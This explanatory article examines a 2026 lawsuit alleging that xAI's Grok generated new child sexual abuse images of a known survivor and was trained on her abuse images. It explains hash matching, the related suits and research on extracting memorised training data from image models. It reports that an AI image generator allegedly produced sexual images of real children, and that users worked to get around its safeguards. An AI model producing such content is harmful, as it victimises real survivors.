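# The lawsuit alleging that Grok made new abuse images of a known survivor

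## The lawsuit and the plaintiff

A woman suing as Jane Doe 1 alleges that Grok, the chatbot and image generator made by Elon Musk's company xAI, turned photographs and videos of her being abused as a small child into new sexual images of her. She alleges that Grok did the same with real images of other people, and she asks the court to let her sue on their behalf too.

She filed her complaint, *Jane Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC*, No. 5:26-cv-09016, in the San Jose division of the US District Court for the Northern District of California on Wednesday, 26 August 2026. Some accounts give 27 August, the date in the file name of a copy Ars Technica posted. No court has ruled on any of the allegations. When the suit became public, neither xAI nor its current owner, SpaceX, answered reporters' requests for comment.

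The complaint's central allegation is that, working from real images, "Grok generated child pornography depicting Plaintiff and class members", as quoted in *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos*, a Guardian report carried by the Irish Examiner. The complaint also alleges that xAI had images of the plaintiff's abuse in its training data, the pictures and text used to develop a model. A court could accept either allegation and reject the other. Several headlines emphasize the training claim, including Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* and Gizmodo's *Grok Not Only Generates Child Porn but Was Also Trained On It*, but the proposed class depends on what Grok generated.

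### Claims, relief and the proposed class

Girard Sharp, Liberty Law and the Marsh Law Firm filed the case, according to YAC News' *Elon Musk's xAI trained Grok on real child rape media* (2026). Gizmodo, quoting the lawyers' press release, confirms two of the three firms. YAC News is an advocacy site, and its tone reflects that. But it cites the complaint by paragraph number, and its account of the plaintiff's history and the alleged use of her images agrees in substance with those of mainstream outlets.

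The main claim rests on 18 U.S.C. § 2255, commonly called Masha's Law, which lets victims of certain federal child-exploitation crimes sue for damages. AFP's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026) puts the damages at no less than $150,000 per violation. A second claim uses 18 U.S.C. § 2252A, a criminal statute on child pornography that also lets people harmed by a violation sue under subsection (f). The source for the second claim is Hetzscholdt's *Doe v. xAI* (2026), a Substack post whose byline credits the text to ChatGPT-5.6. The post is a weak authority, but it links to the complaint and to the docket, the court's list of filings in the case.

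Jane Doe 1 wants a jury trial. She seeks compensation, punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond the loss it caused, and injunctions against generating more abuse images. She also asks the court to order xAI to destroy the illegal material it holds. According to Gizmodo, that request covers all the abuse images Grok has made, including any that never appeared in public and that xAI could use for training.

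A class action lets one person sue on behalf of many with the same grievance. Hetzscholdt describes the proposed class as people in the United States whose childhood pictures or videos Grok altered into material that meets the federal definition of child pornography. The lawyers estimate in the complaint that the class has thousands of members, according to CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos*, but nobody has published a count. The case caption names one plaintiff, although the article's opening presents thousands of victims as if they had already sued. The other people in the proposed class are not part of the case until a judge certifies the class. Under the federal rules, the judge must find, among other things, that the members are numerous, that their claims share common questions and that the plaintiff's claim is typical of theirs.

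Jane Doe 1's lawyers could have trouble showing that her claims are typical of the class. Hetzscholdt defines the class as anyone whose childhood picture Grok altered in this way, whether the original was a school portrait or a record of a crime. Her original was a record of a crime, so xAI could argue that her circumstances are too unusual for her to represent people whose originals were ordinary pictures. Her lawyers could answer that the legal injury is the same whatever the original was. The amount of money at stake depends heavily on the outcome. With one payment of $150,000 per person, a class of 1,000 people would be owed $150 million.

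### The plaintiff

An adult man began abusing the plaintiff when she was of preschool age and continued for years, recording the abuse to distribute it. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children has known her as an identified victim since the early 2000s. The recordings have circulated online ever since, and she still receives official notices when they turn up in criminal cases. This history comes from the complaint, as reported by AFP, CyberScoop and the Irish Examiner. The courts let plaintiffs in such cases use pseudonyms, and the public coverage does not name her.

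Police and child-protection bodies now prefer the term "child sexual abuse material", or CSAM, to "child pornography", because the pictures are records of crimes against children who could not consent. The complaint uses the older phrase because US statutes still do. Such pictures often come in sets that show one child, and offenders copy and trade the sets for decades. Investigators call a set a known series once they have identified the child and catalogued the pictures, and Jane Doe 1 is the victim in one such series.

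The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) is a private non-profit organisation with a role set by federal law. Online companies that become aware of apparent CSAM on their services must report it to NCMEC, which passes the reports to the police. Police forces also send NCMEC copies of the files they seize, and its analysts compare them with the series they know. NCMEC keeps a list of hashes, which are short codes computed from files. A company that holds the list can check uploads against known CSAM without anyone looking at the pictures. According to the complaint, images of Jane Doe 1 have long had well-known hash values.

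The notices she receives come from the FBI's Child Exploitation Notification Program. US law gives crime victims a right to know about court proceedings in their case, and a new case begins each time the police find someone else with a victim's abuse images. Investigators send the files they seize to NCMEC, and NCMEC reports which identified victims appear in them. The FBI's program then tells those victims, or their parents if the victims are still children, that a case involving their images is under way. A victim can use the notice to ask the court for restitution or to send a statement for sentencing. Victims can also opt out of the notices.

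A person shown in a widely traded series of images can therefore receive government notices about strangers for the rest of her life. YAC News quotes the complaint as saying that Jane Doe 1 has received "countless notifications" since the early 2000s. Only YAC News reports that phrase, but CyberScoop confirms that she is in the program and still receives updates.

The complaint also refers to a second child-protection body, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that runs Canada's national tip line for the online sexual exploitation of children. The Centre also operates a system that searches the web for known CSAM and sends removal notices to the companies hosting it. According to the complaint, the Centre identified AI-generated CSAM that depicts Jane Doe 1. Her lawyers told the Guardian that the material was on X and that the Centre identified it by the images' digital fingerprints.

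### Grok, xAI, X and SpaceX

Musk founded xAI in 2023. Its main product, Grok, began as a chatbot and later gained tools that generate pictures and video. Grok can also edit an existing picture according to a user's instructions. X is the social network formerly named Twitter, which Musk bought in 2022. According to KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, Grok came to X in December 2024, when paying subscribers could tag its account in a post, ask for an edit to a picture and get the result as a public reply. xAI took over X in March 2025.

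SpaceX, another Musk company, acquired xAI in February 2026 and then sold shares to the public at a valuation that the Irish Examiner puts at about $1.7 trillion. By July the AI business was called SpaceXAI, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). The name has since changed again. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) lists the defendants in Oregon's November lawsuit over Grok as SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp., SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, X Corp. and SpaceX's own legal entity. The first two look like X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC under new names.

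Jane Doe 1 sued only the two X.AI companies. She did not sue Musk, SpaceX, or X Corp., which runs X, although her complaint alleges that xAI built Grok to alter real photographs and publish the results directly to X.

### The source pictures in this suit and the earlier ones

Women and girls had been suing xAI in the same court since January, several of them also as Jane Doe, so the cases are easy to confuse. The suits differ most in the picture Grok allegedly started from.

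In the first case, a South Carolina woman posted a photograph of herself, fully clothed, to X on 2 January 2026, according to *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026). The next day she found that Grok had publicly posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini. She sued on 23 January, and the case now has four plaintiffs. One of them, who uses the name Ohio Doe, posted a photograph on 1 January and says that Grok made and published at least six altered images of her, according to KQED.

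Lieff Cabraser's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 16 March, has three plaintiffs, two of them still minors. Michigan Public's *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (2026) identifies them as teenagers from Tennessee. They allege that a man made the abuse images from real photographs of them, which YAC News describes as yearbook pictures. When announcing the suit, their lawyers at Lieff Cabraser (2026) also objected to xAI licensing its image generator to outside apps.

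In July the same lawyers amended that complaint. They added two plaintiffs, one from Wyoming and one from Wisconsin, whose family photographs were allegedly used to make abuse images. They also added Stability AI, a developer of image models that anyone can download, as a defendant. Lieff Cabraser also alleges that xAI obstructed a police investigation into the abuse of the new plaintiffs. According to YAC News, the Wyoming woman's case began with her stepfather's use of a snapshot of her at age 11.

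| Suit | Who is suing | Picture from which Grok allegedly worked |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026, No. 5:26-cv-00772 | A South Carolina woman, later with three others | Clothed photographs of adults, posted on X |
| March 2026, No. 5:26-cv-02246 | Three Tennessee teenagers | Ordinary photographs of them as minors |
| July 2026, amendment to the March suit | Jane Doe 4 and one other new plaintiff | Family photographs |
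| August 2026, No. 5:26-cv-09016 | Jane Doe 1, the victim in a known series | Existing CSAM |

In the first three rows, someone could lawfully own the source picture, and the alleged wrong begins with what Grok did to it. In the last row, the source was already a crime for almost anyone to possess, so the case raises a question the other suits do not, which is who had the old images and when. The difference also helps the plaintiff with proof. The Irish Examiner notes that existing CSAM often has hashes that police and child-protection groups can use to trace it, and an ordinary family photograph has no such record.

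YAC News also contrasts the cases by saying that the earlier ones depend on what a user uploaded, whereas "Jane Doe 1 uploaded nothing". The Tennessee teenagers did not upload their pictures to Grok either, so this does not set her apart. A user could still have given Grok one of the old images of Jane Doe 1 and asked for a new one. The passages of the complaint that journalists have quoted do not describe any particular request.

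The table omits many cases. In August the Potts Law Firm announced its fourth lawsuit against xAI over alleged AI-generated CSAM, filed in federal court in Arkansas on behalf of a boy and his parent. Oregon and Virginia sued on 23 November, Oregon under its consumer-protection law.

### The stage of the case

There is little public information about the progress of Jane Doe 1's own suit. Hetzscholdt, citing the docket service PacerMonitor, reported on 30 August that the court had assigned the case to Magistrate Judge Nathanael M. Cousins, that the file contained only opening paperwork, and that the first case-management conference was scheduled for 25 November. The judge and lawyers use such a conference to set the timetable for exchanging evidence and filing motions, and they rarely discuss the merits of the case there.

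It is unclear whether that conference took place, and whether xAI has filed an answer or a motion to dismiss. A defendant in federal court normally has 21 days to respond after receiving the papers, or 60 if it agrees to skip formal delivery. Unless the two sides agreed to an extension, a response would have been due by about November.

The judge may have changed as well. A magistrate judge can decide a civil case in full only if every party consents. If any party declines, the case goes to a district judge. The Northern District of California also has a procedure for declaring a new case related to an older one, which sends the new case to the older case's judge. Judge P. Casey Pitts has the January suit, according to KQED, and that suit is much further along. Its lead lawyers, at Berger Montague, list a 28 September headline about xAI failing to get the suit paused or moved to another court,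 and a 26 October headline about the choice of four firms to lead the "Grok Deepfake Litigation". It is unclear from the headlines whether that litigation includes Jane Doe 1's case.

xAI has given no public answer to her allegations in particular. The nearest thing is a statement that the company sent to Newsweek on 23 November about the Oregon and Virginia suits, which Silverman quotes. It calls sexual content involving minors "abhorrent", "whether real or AI-generated", and blames people who broke the terms of service and worked to get around the safeguards. The company says it tightened those safeguards promptly after the misuse early in the year. The quoted passages do not mention known victims or the pictures on which xAI trained Grok.

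## What shows that the new images depict her

The allegation that Grok turned real images of Jane Doe 1 into new ones combines four claims: that people use AI to make CSAM, that some of this material depicts her, that Grok made it, and that Grok made it from real images of her. Each claim needs different proof. Police and tip lines can show that AI-generated CSAM exists. To show that a picture depicts her, someone must compare it with pictures known to be of her. Showing that Grok made the picture requires some record of its creation, and showing that it was made from real images of her requires a record of what went into the model.

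Journalists cannot look at the images to check whether they depict her, because possessing them is a crime. The public evidence therefore consists of statements by people who may lawfully handle such material, and of what the plaintiff's lawyers say those people found.

### Abuse images made with AI, and with Grok

Canada's national tip line has warned that offenders use AI to make sexualised fakes of children and then demand money from the children (Desai, 2026, *AI is being used to make sexualized deepfakes of teens*).

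There is also good evidence that people have made such material with Grok. Some of it comes from xAI, which can hardly deny that Grok has made abuse images when it is suing users for making them. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July the company sued a South Carolina man for allegedly generating CSAM with Grok, its first case of that kind. According to the Irish Examiner, xAI sued two users in late August who already faced criminal charges, and it wants them to pay the costs of the lawsuits their victims have brought against the company.

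Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026) adds that xAI, in its own lawsuit, counted more than 73,000 reports to NCMEC in 2026 and at least 244 resulting arrests. Tech Times UK is a weak source, but Gizmodo gives the same number of arrests and says they were of people who created or distributed CSAM through Grok. The 73,000 reports are not a count of Grok's output, because the legal duty to report covers any apparent CSAM and the total could include old files that users uploaded as well as pictures that Grok produced.

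The company's public position has changed over the year. On 14 January, Musk wrote that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok. In November, Silverman reports, his company said that bad actors had "found ways to misuse Grok Imagine", its picture and video tool. The company did not admit in that statement that Grok made CSAM, though the suits against users allege that it did.

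The complaint also relies on an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse. The group estimated that Grok made more than three million sexualised images in 11 days around the new year, at least 23,000 of which appeared to depict children, according to CyberScoop. "Sexualised" is a broader category than CSAM, and the group judged apparent age and did not identify anyone. The estimate makes it more believable that Grok could have produced images of Jane Doe 1, but it is not evidence that Grok did.

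### Exact and perceptual hashes

According to her lawyers, the Canadian Centre identified the new images by digital fingerprints, called hashes. A match can mean different things depending on how the software computes the hashes.

A program computes an exact hash by putting every bit of a file, each a 0 or a 1, through a fixed formula that returns a short code. Identical files always give the same code, but changing a single bit changes the code completely, so comparing codes cannot show how similar two files are. Saving a photograph at a smaller size changes its bits and therefore its exact hash, even if no viewer could tell the two pictures apart.

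A perceptual hash describes what a picture looks like. In one simple method, the program shrinks the picture to a grey grid nine squares wide and eight high. It then compares each square with its neighbour on the right, writing 1 if the square is brighter and 0 if it is not. Each row gives eight comparisons, so the eight rows produce a 64-bit code. To compare two pictures, the program counts the positions at which their codes differ.

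Suppose the original is a holiday photograph of a lighthouse. One person makes an identical copy of the file, and another saves a smaller version. A third replaces some rocks in the photograph with a boat and changes nothing else. An image model then generates a new picture of the same lighthouse from another side and in different light. The codes below are invented, and the number in brackets is how many bits differ from the original in that row.

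| Row | Original and identical copy | Resized copy | Edited picture | Wholly new picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11010010 | 11010010 (0) | 11010010 (0) | 01100110 (4) |
| 2 | 10011100 | 10011100 (0) | 10011100 (0) | 11000111 (5) |
| 3 | 00101101 | 00101111 (1) | 00101101 (0) | 10111000 (4) |
| 4 | 11100100 | 11100100 (0) | 11010101 (3) | 11001110 (3) |
| 5 | 01011010 | 01011010 (0) | 01100110 (4) | 11010001 (4) |
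| 6 | 10110001 | 10110001 (0) | 10101011 (3) | 00111010 (4) |
| 7 | 01101110 | 01111110 (1) | 01101110 (0) | 01011010 (3) |
| 8 | 11001001 | 11001001 (0) | 11001001 (0) | 10100011 (4) |
| Differing bits | 0 | 2 | 10 | 31 |
| Same exact hash as the original? | Yes | No | No | No |

The edited picture differs from the original only in rows 4 to 6, where the boat is, and its other 40 bits still match. The new picture differs in 31 of 64 bits, about as many as expected by chance, even though it shows the same lighthouse. This is because the code records a picture's pattern of light and dark, not what or whom it shows. Similarly, a wholly new picture of Jane Doe 1 would normally be no closer to her known series, by this measure, than a picture of a stranger.

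Whoever runs a perceptual system has to decide how many differing bits still count as a match. With a limit of 5, the system would recognise the resized lighthouse but miss the edited one. With a limit of 12, it would recognise both but produce more false matches. If the bits of unrelated pictures behaved like coin tosses, two such pictures would fall within 12 bits of each other about once in 4.4 million comparisons. A company that checks a million uploads against a list of a million hashes makes a trillion comparisons, so it would expect roughly 230,000 false matches with a limit of 12 and fewer than one with a limit of 5. Real photographs often share a layout, which makes chance matches more common than this. Practical systems use longer codes to reduce false matches, and a perceptual match is still only a reason for a trained person to look at the picture, not proof of what it is.

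### Reports that her hash values appeared in Grok's output

According to CyberScoop, the suit alleges that the "well known hash-values" of the plaintiff's old images appeared in Grok's deepfakes. If these are exact hashes, the allegation cannot be right, because an exact hash identifies a specific file. If the hash of an old file turned up on X, somebody had posted that file, and Grok had not generated it.

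The complaint itself may not make this claim. YAC News quotes the phrase about hash values from paragraph 88, where it describes material allegedly "used as a part of the dataset used by xAI". Those hashes concern what xAI trained Grok on, not what Grok produced. The identification by the Canadian Centre comes separately, in paragraph 90, and CyberScoop may have combined the two.

That does not settle the question, because her lawyers also told the Guardian that the Centre had used fingerprints to identify AI-generated images. This could be true in several ways.

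The simplest explanation is that the Centre found original files. CyberScoop quotes the complaint as saying that "CSAM depicting Plaintiff has been found on xAI" in the course of journalism, removal requests and criminal cases. The sentence does not specify AI-generated material, so it could cover copies of the old recordings that people had posted to X. Hashes would be very good evidence that X carried known CSAM, but they would leave open whether Grok had made anything new.

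Grok may instead have edited an old picture and kept most of it. The edited file would have a different exact hash, but it could still be close enough to the original for a perceptual match. This would be the best outcome for the plaintiff, because a confirmed match would show that the picture depicts her and which catalogued picture it came from, though not which program made the edit.

Another possibility is that analysts recognised her by comparing a new picture with the known series, and a lawyer or reporter later called this a fingerprint. Such a finding could be sound, but it would rest on human judgement and would be weaker evidence of which file the new picture was made from.

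Finally, the fingerprint could belong to an AI-generated picture. Once analysts confirm that a new picture is CSAM, they can add its fingerprint to their list, and their software will then find further copies. In that case, someone must have identified the first copy by other means.

The lawyers' account best fits an edited original, because only then could a hash from the old series lead directly to an AI-generated image. This evidence is weak because it relies on a reporter's paraphrase of a lawyer's description of someone else's technical work. The Centre's own records would settle the question.

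### How analysts link a picture to a known victim

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection receives more than 2,200 reports a month through its tip line and sends out thousands of removal notices a month through its web-searching system, Project Arachnid, according to Cybertip.ca. At that scale, software has to do the first sorting. It compares what it finds on the web with hashes of material that analysts have already classified, and passes on suspicious pictures that match nothing for people to assess.

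A hash match links a copy to a known victim through the catalogue, which lists the files that show each child. Somebody identified the child years ago, so neither the software nor the analyst needs to recognise anyone. When NCMEC reports such a match to US investigators, it can also tell them which officer can confirm that the child is real.

Analysts have to compare pictures outside the catalogue by eye, sometimes with the help of software that searches for similar faces or places. They look for features that a new picture shares with a known series, such as the child's appearance, the room or an object in it. INTERPOL, the international police organisation, runs a database that specialist officers in different countries use to make these comparisons, partly so that they don't investigate the case of a child whom another force has already found.

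It is harder to identify a child in an AI-generated picture than in a photograph. Photographs of the same child in the same room share details because the camera recorded what was there, and enough shared details leave little doubt. An image model can produce a room that never existed and a face that resembles several people. Analysts who know a series of images well may still recognise the child from it in a generated picture, particularly if the picture repeats the composition of a known image. But a resemblance in a generated face is weaker evidence than the same resemblance in a photograph, and xAI's lawyers would probably argue this.

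It is unclear how the Centre reached its conclusion about Jane Doe 1. AFP, citing the suit, says only that the Centre identified the material, and YAC News adds little. The Centre is credible because it identifies this kind of material every day and is not a party to the case. But so far the public has learned of its finding only through the plaintiff's complaint and her lawyers, and xAI has had no chance to question the analysts.

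### Why the known series matters

Margaret Mabie, a lawyer at the Marsh Law Firm who represents the plaintiff, says the lawyers know the material shows "an identifiable victim who is still alive" because they can associate it with the series, according to the Irish Examiner. She argues that most cases about AI-generated images lack such a link. In many criminal cases, she told the Guardian, "you cannot prove that the kid in the material is real".

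The difficulty she describes arises because an image model can generate a realistic picture of a child who does not exist. If the police find such a picture on someone's computer, they may have no name, no earlier photograph and no witness, and the defence can say that it shows no real child. The catalogued series of Jane Doe 1 resolves this difficulty because investigators identified her more than 20 years ago and NCMEC has a record of who she is. She is now an adult and can testify.

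Whether an image depicts a real child can decide a case. In late August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, ruled that the First Amendment protects the private possession at home of AI-generated abuse images that depict no real person. Jankowicz (2026), in *When “Virtual” Abuse Has Real Victims*, discussed that ruling alongside Jane Doe 1's suit and objected that the judges had ignored the harm such images do. The ruling does not bind a court in California and concerned a criminal defendant, so its direct effect on this case is small. Its protection also would not extend to images that depict Jane Doe 1, because she is a real person.

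Mabie argues persuasively that the series proves the child in the original recordings was real and is alive. But the series does not prove that a given new picture shows that child. Mabie assumes this when she says that the lawyers can "associate" the picture with the series. If the association is a perceptual match with a catalogued file, there is little room for doubt. If it is an analyst's judgement of likeness, xAI could accept everything she says about the series and still hire an expert to dispute the likeness. Her argument also does not show which program made the picture.

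### What would tie the images to Grok

The public evidence is weakest for the claim that the new images depict her. The complaint, as quoted by CyberScoop, alleges that "xAI, using Grok, has generated images depicting Plaintiff" and the series in which she is the victim. No published account of the complaint describes the evidence behind this allegation.

The accounts differ on where the images were. Her lawyers told the Guardian that the material was on X. According to YAC News, paragraph 90 places it "on xAI". xAI is a company, so this could mean Grok's own website or app, or X, which xAI had taken over. The difference matters because people can post pictures to X from any image generator or camera, so finding an AI-generated picture there doesn't show that Grok made it.

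Plaintiffs in the other suits against xAI have better evidence. Those in the January suit can point to the public replies in which Grok's account posted the altered pictures, which show where the pictures came from. The Wyoming woman who joined the Tennessee teenagers' suit has evidence from a police investigation. Officers searched her stepfather's devices and told her that he had used Grok because it responded to his prompts more readily than other models did, according to her lawyer (Michigan Public, 2026). Nobody has published comparable evidence for Jane Doe 1.

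She may already have evidence that images made with Grok depict her. The complaint mentions criminal investigations, arrests and convictions in connection with CSAM of her "on xAI". A conviction leaves a court file, which might record the program the defendant used. A federal prosecution over Grok images of her could also have produced an FBI notice with a case number. The press coverage identifies no such case.

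According to the complaint, as quoted by CyberScoop, police submissions to NCMEC have included "hundreds of thousands of files" connected with her. Police forces seized these files over about two decades, and the same picture can count again each time an officer finds another copy. The number shows how widely the series has spread, not how many different pictures exist or how many Grok made.

Several basic facts about the new images are not public:

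| Missing fact | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| The number of images | Whether the Centre found one picture or many, and how many violations she could claim |
| The dates of the images | Whether Grok had the necessary features at the time |
| The accounts that posted them | Whether Grok's own account published them or a user did, and whom the police could question |
| xAI's logs of the requests | Whether Grok made the pictures, and whether a user supplied an old one |
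| A provenance mark, meaning a label or hidden signal that a generator adds to its output | Which program made the pictures |
| The Centre's analysis | Whether the identification rests on a hash match or on an analyst's judgement |

If the Centre first saw an image before Grok could have made it, another program made it. X users could not ask Grok's account for edits before December 2024. Image generation opened to everyone on X a year later, and xAI restricted it again on 8 January 2026, according to KQED. An image first seen in the weeks when anyone could use the feature would fit the plaintiff's claim but would not prove it.

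xAI's logs matter most, because they could show both what a user submitted and what Grok returned. If xAI kept the submitted picture, an expert could compute its hash and compare it with those of the catalogued series. A match would show that Grok had received a real image of Jane Doe 1. If the logs showed a request in words alone, her lawyers would have to look for her images in the training data instead. It is not known how long xAI keeps such records, or whether it has any that concern her.

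A complaint only has to state facts that make the plaintiff's case plausible, so these gaps do not mean that the claim is weak. She can then use the court's powers to demand records from xAI. Her lawyers also have good reasons to publish little. They cannot file the pictures publicly, and a post, an account name or an exact date could help people find the images or identify her. But until xAI's records or the Centre's analysis reach the court, the claim that Grok made these particular images depends on her lawyers' statements.

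### The other people in the proposed class

The complaint offers much less about anyone else. It alleges that Grok used "real images of Plaintiff and class members" and that the class numbers in the thousands. No press account mentions a second person whom the complaint describes individually, or an identification like the Canadian Centre's for anyone but Jane Doe 1.

The estimate that 23,000 images appeared to depict children doesn't establish how many real children were victims. One child could appear in dozens of the images, and some may show adults who look young or people who don't exist. The number of victims could therefore be smaller than 23,000, but it could also be much larger, because the estimate covers only 11 days.

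It is also unclear who belongs to the class. Sarah London, one of the plaintiff's lawyers, referred in a press release to "the abuse images of every other survivor in this class", which suggests people whose abuse someone had already recorded. The class definition that Hetzscholdt reports is broader because it does not require the original picture to show abuse. Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* (2026) says that Jane Doe 1's class could consist of thousands of minors, but she is an adult, and the definition depends on a person's age in the picture rather than their age today. The definition closely resembles the one in the Tennessee teenagers' suit, so the two classes would largely consist of the same people. In that suit, Lieff Cabraser proposes to represent everyone in the United States whose real images as minors Grok altered into sexualised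 ones, and also speaks of thousands.

For survivors with a known series, lawyers could repeat whatever the Canadian Centre did for Jane Doe 1. Someone whose new image was made from a school portrait has no catalogued series, gets no notices from the FBI, and may never learn that the image exists. xAI's logs might contain the portrait, but they record a file and an account, and the person pictured is often someone other than the uploader whom the company couldn't identify.

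## How old photographs could become new images

An image generator could produce a new picture of Jane Doe 1 in three ways. A user could supply an old picture of her for the model to edit. A user could instead supply an ordinary photograph of her, and the model would take her likeness from it and fill in the rest from patterns in pictures of other people. Or the model could have memorised pictures of her during training, so nobody would need to supply one.

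Only memorisation requires xAI to have trained Grok on her images. AFP, summarising the complaint, wrote that Grok "drew on" the decades-old material, which could mean either editing or memorisation.

### Editing a supplied picture

Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a dog on a beach and asks for snow. Software turns the photograph into numbers, and the model computes a new picture from those numbers and the instruction. The dog keeps its markings and pose because the photograph was part of the input. This process does not change the model's parameters, which are the numbers set during training, so the model keeps no trace of the dog, though the company may keep a copy of the upload.

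Grok can make new images from existing ones. When xAI announced Aurora, an image model it built for Grok, it wrote that Aurora could "take inspiration from or directly edit user-provided images". Cloudflare's developer documentation page *Grok Imagine Image* describes the same ability in a newer model.

If a user gave Grok one of the old recordings, xAI would have failed by accepting the file and returning a sexual picture. The survivor's images have been on hash lists for years, so a check at upload could have stopped an identical copy before the model processed it. xAI has not said publicly whether it ran such a check.

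### Taking a likeness from an ordinary photograph

Someone might supply a portrait of their grandfather and ask to see him as a young astronaut on the Moon, though no such photograph exists. The model takes his face from the portrait. It bases the spacesuit, the harsh light and the look of a younger man on patterns in millions of other pictures. The result may share almost nothing with the portrait except the likeness.

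There is no sharp line between this and editing, but the difference matters here because the source picture need not show abuse. In the Wyoming woman's case, the alleged source was a family snapshot, and CyberScoop reports that her stepfather allegedly made thousands of images with Grok. That account could be true even if xAI never trained on pictures of her. An ordinary childhood photograph of Jane Doe 1 could have been used in the same way, in which case the old recordings might never have reached xAI.

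A model's ability to make abuse images does not prove that anyone trained it on them, because image models can combine things that appeared only separately in their training pictures. In *An Analytic Theory of Creativity in Convolutional Diffusion Models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2025) worked out mathematically how simple image models do this. The models assemble a new picture from small patches that resemble patches of many different training pictures. The formula closely predicted what real models of this simple kind produced.

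A hash check at upload would not catch an ordinary photograph, because it isn't on any list of known abuse images. If Grok took her likeness from such a photograph, the criticism of xAI would be that it chose to let Grok make sexual pictures of real people and did not check the results well enough.

### Memorising pictures during training

Most research on memorised pictures concerns diffusion models. To train one, a program adds random speckle to a picture, has the model estimate the speckle, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the next estimate. After very many adjustments, the model can start from pure speckle and remove it in steps until a picture appears. Aurora is instead autoregressive, meaning it builds a picture as a sequence of codes and predicts each code from the ones before it.

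Neither method stores the training files, which would be far too large to fit in the model. Stable Diffusion 1.4, a widely used model from 2022, has about 890 million parameters, and its developers trained it on about 160 million pictures. At four bytes per parameter, that is about 22 bytes per picture, enough for a few words of text. But some pictures affect the parameters more than others. If a picture occurs a hundred times in the training data, training adjusts the parameters toward it a hundred times, and the model may become able to produce a close copy.

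*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) showed that an image generator can reproduce pictures from its training data. The researchers took the 350,000 most-duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data and had the model generate 500 images from each picture's caption, 175 million in all. When a model has memorised a picture, many of the 500 images are nearly identical, so the researchers looked for such clusters and compared them with the originals. They found 94 copies by a strict numerical measure and 109 when they also judged by eye. The higher count is about one in 3,200 of the pictures tested, which were the ones most likely to be memorised. Most of the copied pictures appeared at least 100 times in the training data, although the search favoured such pictures because it began with duplicates.

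Image models can sometimes reproduce a picture that appeared only once in their training data. Carlini and colleagues also tested Imagen, a Google model, on 500 unusual pictures and recovered three that had appeared only once. The same method recovered none from Stable Diffusion in 10,000 attempts. In a separate experiment with small models and tiny pictures, removing duplicates before training only reduced the number of pictures they could extract from 1,280 to 986.

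A later paper, *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire et al., 2025), explains why copying is rare in large models. It found that a model starts to produce good new pictures early in training and starts to copy only much later. This delay grows in proportion to the number of training pictures. With billions of pictures, training normally ends before the model can copy one that occurs once. A heavily duplicated picture has less of this protection because the model trains on it far more often.

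Autoregressive models may be more prone to copying. Kowalczuk and colleagues (2025) extracted 698 training pictures from one such model in *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*. That model is the same broad type as Aurora, but its developers trained it many times over on about 1.3 million pictures, whereas xAI trained Aurora on "billions of examples from the internet". The result shows that models of this type can memorise training pictures, but it does not establish a rate for Grok.

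There is direct evidence that an xAI model memorised text. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) got Grok 3 to reproduce about 70% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word. The internet holds many copies of that book. There seems to be no comparable public test of Grok's image models.

### Files copied for twenty years

How likely Grok is to have memorised Jane Doe 1's images depends on how many copies were in xAI's training data. People have copied the images since the early 2000s, which makes memorisation seem likely, but copies on seized hard drives or in closed forums do not count towards that number.

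xAI also says that it removes duplicates. In SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act that carries the company's new name, it lists deduplication among the steps it applies to public datasets. If xAI did the same for its image generator, twenty years of copying would matter much less.

The memorisation that Carlini and colleagues tested also would not explain the new images Jane Doe 1 complains of, because it produces near copies of old ones. To place her in a new scene without being given a picture of her, a model would need to have learned a likeness of her that it could reuse. Models do this for famous actors because their training data contains thousands of pictures of each actor under the same name. It is unknown whether xAI's data contained enough pictures of Jane Doe 1, with text that linked them.

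For these reasons, memorisation is the least likely of the three explanations for any particular new image of her. It would also be the most damaging for xAI, because the company itself would have collected images of her abuse, failed to remove them and used them to build a product, without any user supplying a picture.

Grok could also have been trained on her images without memorising them. The images would then have helped shape what Grok can generate, but it would not be able to depict her from training alone. The training allegation could therefore be true even if every new image of her began with a user's upload.

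### The argument that xAI trained on her images

The complaint states as fact that xAI's dataset included CSAM depicting her, but no published account describes a document, witness or model test that shows this directly. The claim is reportedly an inference from three points: CSAM was on X, xAI's terms let it train on public posts and on Grok's outputs, and its published filtering practices do not list CSAM among the material it excludes.

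Linda Yaccarino, then X's chief executive, told the US Senate in January 2024 that the company had sent 850,000 reports to NCMEC in the previous year. This is good evidence that people post CSAM to X and that X finds a great deal of it. The only public information about where material depicting Jane Doe 1 appeared is the complaint's statement that it turned up "on xAI". A file that X removed within minutes would have had little chance of reaching a training set, but the chance would have been higher if the file stayed up for months.

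X's terms support the next step, and they have become broader. MacRumors' *X Training Grok AI On Tweets Without Notifying Users* (2024) compares two versions of X's wording, which covered people's exchanges with Grok in June 2024 and also their X posts by late July. X widened its definition of "Content" again on 15 January 2026, according to *Grok privacy*, a guide by the privacy company Anonyome. As of June 2026, X could still share public posts with xAI for training unless the user switched the setting off, according to Martisiute's *Twitter AI Training Opt Out Guide* (2026).

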